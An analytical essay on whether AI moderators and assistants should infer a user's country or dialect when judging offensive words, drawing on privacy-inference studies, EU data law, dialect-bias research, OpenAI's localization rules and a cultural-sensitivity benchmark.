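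This test measured whether models know each variety, not whether they can locate an author. Locating an author can be easier, because a single word such as *weón* (roughly "mate") suggests Chile, but many short posts contain no such word. A variety can also cover several countries. The researchers' category for Mexico and Central America includes seven.

The topic of a post can point to a more specific place. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a milky spiced tea. The Industrial Area is a district of Doha, karak is popular in the Gulf, and 28 is a plausible price in Qatari riyals, so the writer is probably in Qatar. But most people who live in Qatar come from other countries, so the post gives little evidence of whose usage the writer follows.

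### What language models infer from ordinary text

Language models can combine clues like these without special training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred the user's location correctly 86% of the time. It was still correct about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had removed place names, organisations and other identifying details. Such a tool can leave in phrases like "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

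These scores are probably higher than a platform would get for its average user. The comments came from forums that the researchers expected to reveal personal details, and the "correct" answers were the researchers' own conclusions from reading the profiles.

Newer tests on invented text give similar results. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o inferred about 71% of personal attributes, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68%, and small open models 41% to 58%. Place is one of the easier attributes to infer. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, correctly inferred location 74% of the time and place of birth 84%, but education only 16%.

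Small models can also do much worse. Hossain, Roy and Das (2025), in *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, asked three of them which of five regions a comment came from. The models named the right region for 39% (37 of 94), 10% (37 of 353) and 24% (63 of 265) of the hateful comments they had each recognized as hateful. Random guessing would get about 20% right. The researchers had translated the comments into English, which removed most clues from language and variety.

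The best evidence comes from people who reported their own country. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in four countries. They removed messages in which users described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each user's country from the rest. The model was right for 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. For the typical user whose country it identified, the first 5% of the history was enough.

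Brazilians often revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The model tended to guess that people who wrote fluent English without local slang or currency were American. It also treated technical skill as a sign of living in the West. Of the 124 guesses that named a country outside the study, 113 were the US or the UK.

The filter wasn't designed to remove place names, so some users may have mentioned their own city. A safety classifier that sees only one post would have much less evidence, but an assistant often doesn't need to infer anything. Before filtering, about 4% of messages contained information about the user's location or movements.

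Users aren't good at foreseeing these inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked what a language model could work out from them. In 48% of cases, participants recognized the attribute that the text gave away, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at over 60%.

Participants found the risk hard to avoid even when they knew about it. When they rewrote a text to hide a particular attribute, they succeeded in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT succeeded in half. One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", which still pointed to Munich. A participant hid the location better by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed "man".

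### When a guess is better than a single rule

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the word. If a word is a slur for a share $m$ of the people who use it and harmless for the rest, allowing it everywhere gets $m$ of the judgments wrong, and banning it everywhere gets $1-m$ wrong. If a missed slur and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the best single rule is the one that makes fewer mistakes.

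A platform could instead follow the guessed country. If the guess is wrong with probability $e$ for either group, its share of mistakes is

$$me + (1-m)e = e$$

The guess is therefore better than the best single rule only if $e$ is smaller than both $m$ and $1-m$. For 1,000 posts and a guess that is wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

| | $m$ = 30% | $m$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everywhere | 300 missed slurs | 50 missed slurs |
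| Ban everywhere | 700 wrongful removals | 950 wrongful removals |
| Follow the guess | 30 missed slurs, 70 wrongful removals | 5 missed slurs, 95 wrongful removals |
| The guess helps if $e$ is below | 30% | 5% |

The same guess cuts mistakes by two-thirds for the first word but doubles them for the second. When slurs are rare, even a small error rate among the many harmless speakers causes more mistakes than the guess prevents by catching slurs.

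The two errors may not be equally bad. If a missed slur costs $c_1$ and a wrongful removal costs $c_2$, the guess helps when

$$e < \frac{\min\left(mc_1,\ (1-m)c_2\right)}{mc_1 + (1-m)c_2}$$

| Cost of a missed slur : cost of a wrongful removal | Highest useful $e$, $m$ = 30% | Highest useful $e$, $m$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 : 1 | 44% | 14% |
| 10 : 1 | 19% | 34% |

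Guessing where a speaker is from helps most when banning a word everywhere and allowing it everywhere are about equally bad. Taking slurs more seriously therefore doesn't always strengthen the case for guessing. At 10 to 1, banning the 30% word everywhere is so much better than allowing it that a guess has to be fairly accurate to improve on the ban.

In practice, guesses about where a speaker is from are also wrong more often for some groups than others. Imagine that 30% of ambiguous posts containing "Paki" come from Britain and 70% from Pakistan, and that a platform removes each post unless it guesses that the writer is from Pakistan. If it fails to recognize 47% of the Pakistani writers, as Llama did, it wrongly removes 329 of every 1,000 posts. Even if it mistakes only 2% of the British writers for Pakistanis, it makes 335 mistakes in total, more than the 300 it would make by allowing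 the word everywhere.

An IP address would be far more accurate for people who write from home, with fewer than ten mistakes per 1,000 posts at the error rate in Nabi and colleagues' test. But if 6% of the people who use a word live outside the country whose usage they follow, even locating everyone perfectly would give the wrong usage for that 6%. That error rate would be low enough for the first word in the table but not for the second. People within a country also use words differently, as Ecuadorians do with "cholo", which adds to $e$ however well the platform identifies the country.

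### Location, profiling and ethnic origin in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition mentions location data. A country that a platform attaches to a user's account is therefore personal data, whether the user supplied it or the platform guessed it.

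The law also defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, for example by predicting their location or movements. A model that guesses a user's home country from old posts seems to fit this definition.

The GDPR allows profiling if the platform has a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's, tells users what it is doing, and collects no more data than it needs. Stricter rules apply when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding one comment probably doesn't have such effects, but closing an account that someone relies on for income might.

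A company generally can't process data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", which is *special-category data*, without explicit consent or another specific exception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2017 discrimination case that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself justify presuming their ethnic origin. A label such as "Ecuador" is therefore probably ordinary personal data, while "Kurdish" is special-category data. "Turkish speaker in Germany" is in between, and it reveals more about ethnic origin the more a platform combines it with names, religion or language variety.

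The rule also covers information that a platform infers rather than asks for. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that the extra protection covers such indirect disclosure. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A platform that wrongly labels a Turk as Kurdish may therefore be processing special-category data.

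Zaman and Garimella argue that laws like the GDPR give people "virtually no protection" against inferred data. Given these rulings, that understates what the law covers, but it is closer to the truth in practice, because users can't easily challenge a guess they don't know exists.

### Exiles and minorities

A stored guess can be dangerous if it reaches the wrong people. An Egyptian dissident in Berlin might post under a false name in Egyptian Arabic. Suppose the forum has 10,000 members, of whom 200 write Egyptian Arabic and 300 are in Berlin. If dialect and location are unrelated, the two labels together narrow the search to about six people.

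To treat emigrants well, a system needs to notice when someone's language variety doesn't match their location, but that mismatch is often what makes the person easy to find. The same applies to minorities whose variety is rare where they live. Staab and colleagues warn that someone could use inferred attributes to link anonymous posts to a real person, then stalk that person or target them politically.

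Assistants have access to many of the same clues. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that Google's Gemini collected location information from adult users by default. They also report that if Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt, the company could keep the conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. A mistaken harm judgment can therefore also reduce a user's privacy. If a classifier flags an ordinary Ecuadorian phrase, the company may keep the conversation, and whatever it reveals about the user's origins, for longer.

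### Prejudice against dialects

Identifying a speaker's variety may also bias a model against the speaker. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the speakers were like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English speakers with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder trial, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers, compared with 22.8% of Standard American English speakers.

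Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and it wouldn't be sensible to use them as judges. The study still matters for harm judgments because the prejudice didn't depend on a label. A model can react to the language variety in a post even if the platform never tries to identify that variety.

Labeling the speaker may not help. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that models were biased against German dialect speakers, and that the bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the text was written in dialect.

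Human annotators have reacted in the opposite way. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was probably in African American English. They may have considered that a word could mean something different to the speaker. A model might use the label the same way, or it might fall back on a stereotype. A developer can check by running the model on the same harmless posts with and without the label and comparing the false alarms for each language variety.

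### Less intrusive designs

A platform can limit the privacy risk by collecting only the speaker's country. Discarding more precise location data loses little, because an IP address identifies the city far less reliably than the country. The main exception is words like *aboki*, whose meaning changes within a country. A developer who runs a service for one market can skip the lookup by stating the market in the policy.

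The platform can also check each post against a list of words known to vary by country, and look up the speaker's country only when it finds one. If one post in a thousand contains such a word, the platform can judge the other 999 without knowing where the speakers are.

A third option is to use the country for a single judgment and then delete it. That would protect the dissident in Berlin much better than a permanent label. But it makes appeals harder, because a reviewer needs to know which country's usage the system applied. The platform could name the country in the notice it sends to the user, for example "We read this word as people use it in Spain." The user could then correct a wrong guess, and the platform wouldn't need to keep a history of everyone's guessed origins. Deletion also depends on the company carrying it out and the courts allowing it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI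 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

Finally, the platform can ask speakers where they are from, but this interrupts them. If one question is a tenth as bad as a wrong judgment, asking about 1,000 ambiguous posts is as bad as making 100 mistakes. Asking is therefore better than the best single rule for the word that is a slur for 30% of its users, where that rule makes 300 mistakes, but worse for the word that is a slur for 5%, where the best rule makes only 50.

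The platform could ask users what they mean instead of where they are from. For *vete a fregar a otro lado*, it could ask whether the writer means "go and bother someone else" or "go and do the washing-up". Some people will lie, as they can about their country, but an honest answer resolves the ambiguity wherever the writer is from.

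## What an assistant should adapt to a user's country, and what it should not

An assistant can ask writers what they mean more easily than a platform can, because it is already in a conversation with them. When judging harm, a moderator mainly decides whether to leave up a finished post that somebody else wrote, usually for many readers. An assistant judges the user's request and then its own reply, which often has only one reader, and it can answer, ask a question, add a note or refuse.

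An assistant that adds a note about how *vete a fregar a otro lado* may sound in Spain doesn't have to decide whose reading is right.

A note also makes a wrong guess less harmful. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with messages containing a word that is a slur in 5% of them. Helping everyone without comment lets 50 slurs through. If the assistant adds a note every time, 950 of the notes are unnecessary. If an unnecessary note is a fiftieth as bad as a missed slur, the 950 notes are as bad as 19 missed slurs, so adding notes is worthwhile if at least 20 of the 50 writers change the word as a result. That is plausible when the writers don't know how the word will sound, but not when they want to offend.

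When a user asks for a wedding speech or a comment to post online, other people will hear or read it, so the assistant has to consider that audience as well as the user.

### OpenAI's rules on localization

Governments have told OpenAI that they want AI systems adapted to their countries, not just translated. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula, and sets limits on such changes. Localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds.

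These limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule in it has a level of authority:

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't produce slurs or other hateful content about protected groups, except in contexts such as education |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | OpenAI or the developer | Give legal or medical information without definitive advice |
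| User | OpenAI, the developer or the user, explicitly | Present facts objectively |
| Guideline | Any of them, even by implication | Don't avoid a topic because it is controversial |

In ChatGPT, localization can override only guidelines, unless the law requires more. A Uruguayan version could therefore be more informal but couldn't use slurs. It could still treat *negrito* as an affectionate nickname without breaking that rule, because the word has that meaning in Uruguay. The Spec also lets an assistant translate hateful text that the user supplies, so it should translate the cousin's message containing "Paki" whether the user is in Lahore or Leeds.

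The limit on localization doesn't cover the rule against avoiding controversial topics, because that rule is only a guideline. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which an assistant should answer directly. But the user-level rule on objectivity overlaps with much of it.

The limits on localization apply to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow these limits, but doesn't require it. A developer could therefore build a local app that argues for a government's point of view, as long as the app follows the root and system rules and OpenAI's usage policies.

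OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitment never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also calls the Spec a target and says that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it. These rules are from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI updated it in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in the *Model Release Notes* mention no changes on localization or local law.

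Askell and Carlsmith present *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, as a step towards AI that embodies "the best in humanity". That aim alone doesn't determine whose idea of the best should count when countries disagree.

The Spec also covers cases where an assistant doesn't know which place a user means. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. An assistant could handle *fregar* the same way, by saying which country's usage it has assumed.

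An assistant can also ask who will read a message, but OpenAI doesn't want it to decide whether to refuse by asking about the user's intent. That seems sensible, since a user who wants to insult someone can deny it.

### Noticing a taboo the user didn't mention

An assistant can add a useful note only if it notices the problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants do, using a set of everyday requests called the Cultural Benchmark. It has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, five for each of 20 local taboos, customs or laws.

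In Turkey, for example, many people consider throwing bread away disrespectful. In the scenarios based on this taboo, the user plans to do so without realizing it could offend people, and mentions this only in passing in a longer request about something else. AI models found the taboos and wrote the scenarios, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones.

The score, called the Cultural Sensitivity Rate, is the percentage of a model's relevant replies that show awareness of the hidden problem. The table gives scores for some of the ten large models, both averaged across all ten countries and separately for the four countries whose languages are English, Spanish, Arabic and Turkish.

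| Model | All ten countries | US | Spain | UAE | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 90% | 73% | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 73% | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 85% | 57% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 60% | 84% | 57% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 56% | 21% | 14% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | 25% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Average of all ten models | 50% | 70% | 47% | 44% | 39% |

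Several of these models have successors that may do better. Models that local companies and institutes built for particular languages did much worse. The three Turkish ones, all fairly small, scored between 0% and 2%.

The large models often failed to mention a norm that they seemed able to recognize. They recognized the taboo 83% of the time when Choi and colleagues gave them a short question focused on it, compared with 50% in the longer scenarios. Grok 4.20 fell from 84% on the short questions to 25% in the scenarios. The two formats also differed in length and framing, so distraction may not explain the whole drop.

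The benchmark pairs each language with only one country. Spanish is paired with Spain, Arabic with the UAE, English with the US and Turkish with Turkey. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would give a Mexican user advice that suits only Spain, and it can't separate the effect of a country from that of its language.

In seven of the countries, the researchers also gave the models the scenarios in English. Scores rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points in Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, and fell by 0.9 to 6.3 points in Spain, France and Germany. The gap between the US and Turkey was 31 points, so the language of the request probably explains little of it. The Turkish taboos may instead have been harder to spot. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina in future work, which would be a much better test because the three countries share a language.

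The score also doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings. Every scenario contains a problem, so a model that lectured users about etiquette in every reply could score very well, even though someone who grew up in Izmir doesn't need a chatbot to explain local bread etiquette.

### Understanding, mentioning and enforcing

One of the benchmark's six categories, "Legal Landmines", includes blasphemy laws and bans on insulting royalty. A model gets credit for recognizing such a law whether it warns the user about a legal risk or scolds the user for disrespect.

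An assistant *understands* a norm if it can take the norm into account when interpreting a request. It *mentions* the norm if it tells the user about it. It *enforces* the norm if it refuses or changes its answer so that the user has to comply.

| Request | Understanding | Mentioning | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning plan that includes throwing out old bread in Turkey | Knows why this may offend | Suggests giving the bread away | Refuses to include that step |
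| A message to a woman in Madrid with *fregar* | Knows both senses | Explains how she may read it | Replaces the verb without saying so |
| A joke about Turkey's president | Knows that insulting him is a crime there | Warns a user in Turkey who plans to post it | Refuses to write the joke |

An assistant should understand as many norms as possible, including ones its developers reject. For example, it can't warn a user about a repressive law it doesn't know about. Whether it should mention a norm depends mostly on whether the user would want to hear about it.

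An assistant needs a separate justification for enforcing a country's norm on a user, because people in the same country often disagree and the user may not share the norm. If the assistant is wrong about the user's values, the user can ignore a note about the norm, but a refusal leaves them without the help they asked for.

OpenAI bans its models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism, but they must still refuse to help with illicit activities. The company itself monitors for misuse and, after human review, may notify the police of cases such as an imminent threat of serious violence.

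### Laws and majorities that target people

The most serious objection to following a user's country is that its laws or majority opinion may be directed against minorities or critics.

In July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered some content from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, blocked after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies to users. Many of the replies were vulgar, and a developer could reasonably stop a chatbot from volunteering obscenities about anyone. But insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors have used the law against journalists and ordinary social media users.

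In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated Vedat Şorli's freedom of expression by convicting him and giving him a suspended prison sentence for Facebook posts that included a caricature of Erdoğan. The court called on Turkey to bring the law he was convicted under into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

To avoid further trouble, a developer could train its assistant not to joke about Erdoğan in Turkish. That would also restrict Turkish speakers in Berlin, where the Turkish law doesn't apply.

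Even a change of wording can do harm. In 2023, Iraq's media regulator told media and social media companies to write "sexual deviance" instead of "homosexuality". A 2024 law then made same-sex relations punishable by 10 to 15 years in prison. The new term condemns the people it describes, though replacing one term with another might look like a permissible change of language under OpenAI's policy. The root-level ban on demeaning language is the better safeguard.

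If an assistant followed the speaker's country when choosing a word for gay people, it would call a gay man in Baghdad a deviant because his government prefers that word. Following the audience might not help him either, if he were writing to neighbours who agreed with the government.

Refusing to follow such rules also has drawbacks. A government can block the whole service, and the man in Baghdad would then lose an assistant that might have warned him about the law or helped him contact a lawyer abroad. A company that overrides local law also imposes its own view of which laws are legitimate, and critics of a single global standard have good reason to distrust that.

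### A fixed floor of rights

Defenders of local adaptation can reply that an assistant should adapt only within fixed limits that protect people's rights. The developer first decides what the assistant will never do in any country, then lets language, examples and manners vary. OpenAI's rules roughly follow this design. They forbid using its models for persecution or mass surveillance anywhere, and localization can't override that ban.

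In Baghdad, such an assistant could write in Iraqi Arabic, explain the 2024 law and suggest a discreet way to phrase a message. It should use a neutral word for homosexuality and refuse to help anyone work out which of their neighbours are gay. Understanding the local norm helps the assistant protect the user from people who would enforce it.

The floor works best if legal restrictions depend on location and never on the variety of a language. OpenAI says the applicable law may depend on where the developer and the user are. The Egyptian dissident in Berlin should therefore get an answer that complies with German law, even if he writes in Egyptian Arabic. If the system applied Egyptian law because of his dialect, he would still face Egypt's censorship after leaving the country. Developers could make a similar mistake with a whole language, as when Zhao and colleagues used Saudi Arabia's rules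 to represent Arabic.

### Disputes that the floor leaves open

People can agree that an assistant should apply some minimum moral standards in every country and still disagree about how much those standards should cover. OpenAI wants its models to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery are wrong. On other moral questions, it generally wants them to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side.

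Suppose a user asks whether gay sex should be a crime. In 1994, the UN's Human Rights Committee found that a ban in Tasmania violated the right to privacy. On that view, the assistant should say that criminalization is wrong. But dozens of countries still have such laws, so a minimum standard limited to what nearly every government accepts would not answer the question. Such a standard attracts wide agreement because it avoids most current disputes. A more demanding minimum would protect more people, but it would be close to the single global standard that local adaptation was supposed to soften.

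Human rights bodies also disagree with each other. The UN committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with freedom of expression in most circumstances. But in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's €480 fine against a woman for suggesting that Muhammad was a paedophile. A developer who wants a rule on religious satire could cite either body.

Those rulings concern what a state may punish. An assistant that declines to write a joke leaves the user free to write it, so its threshold for refusing can be lower than the one the Rabat test sets for criminal incitement. But an assistant that refuses a request only in some countries still needs a reason, especially if the refusal protects a powerful person or a majority religion.

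OpenAI's exception for legal compliance raises a harder problem. Its models should obey local law in ways consistent with its fixed principles, one of which forbids using the models for "eroding participation in civic processes". It is unclear whether a ban on insulting the president counts as eroding participation. If it does, OpenAI shouldn't help to enforce it. If it doesn't, ChatGPT could leave out the offending joke and tell the user why.

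Telling users about an omission is much better than hiding it, because they then know to look elsewhere. For example, an assistant might say that it left out satire of the president because of a Turkish court order. But the user still doesn't get the satire, and a government could forbid the notice as well.

Even the rule about facts leaves room for judgment. Most historians describe the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians from 1915 as genocide, while Turkey's government rejects the term. Under OpenAI's policy, users in Istanbul and Los Angeles should get the same substance. The user in Istanbul may have learned the official Turkish account at school and want a longer explanation of why most historians reject it. Adding that explanation tailors the answer to the reader but also changes how much space each view gets.

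A developer could test for this by asking the same question from several countries and listing the main facts in each reply. A fact that appears in the Los Angeles reply but not the Istanbul one would matter more than differences in length or order.
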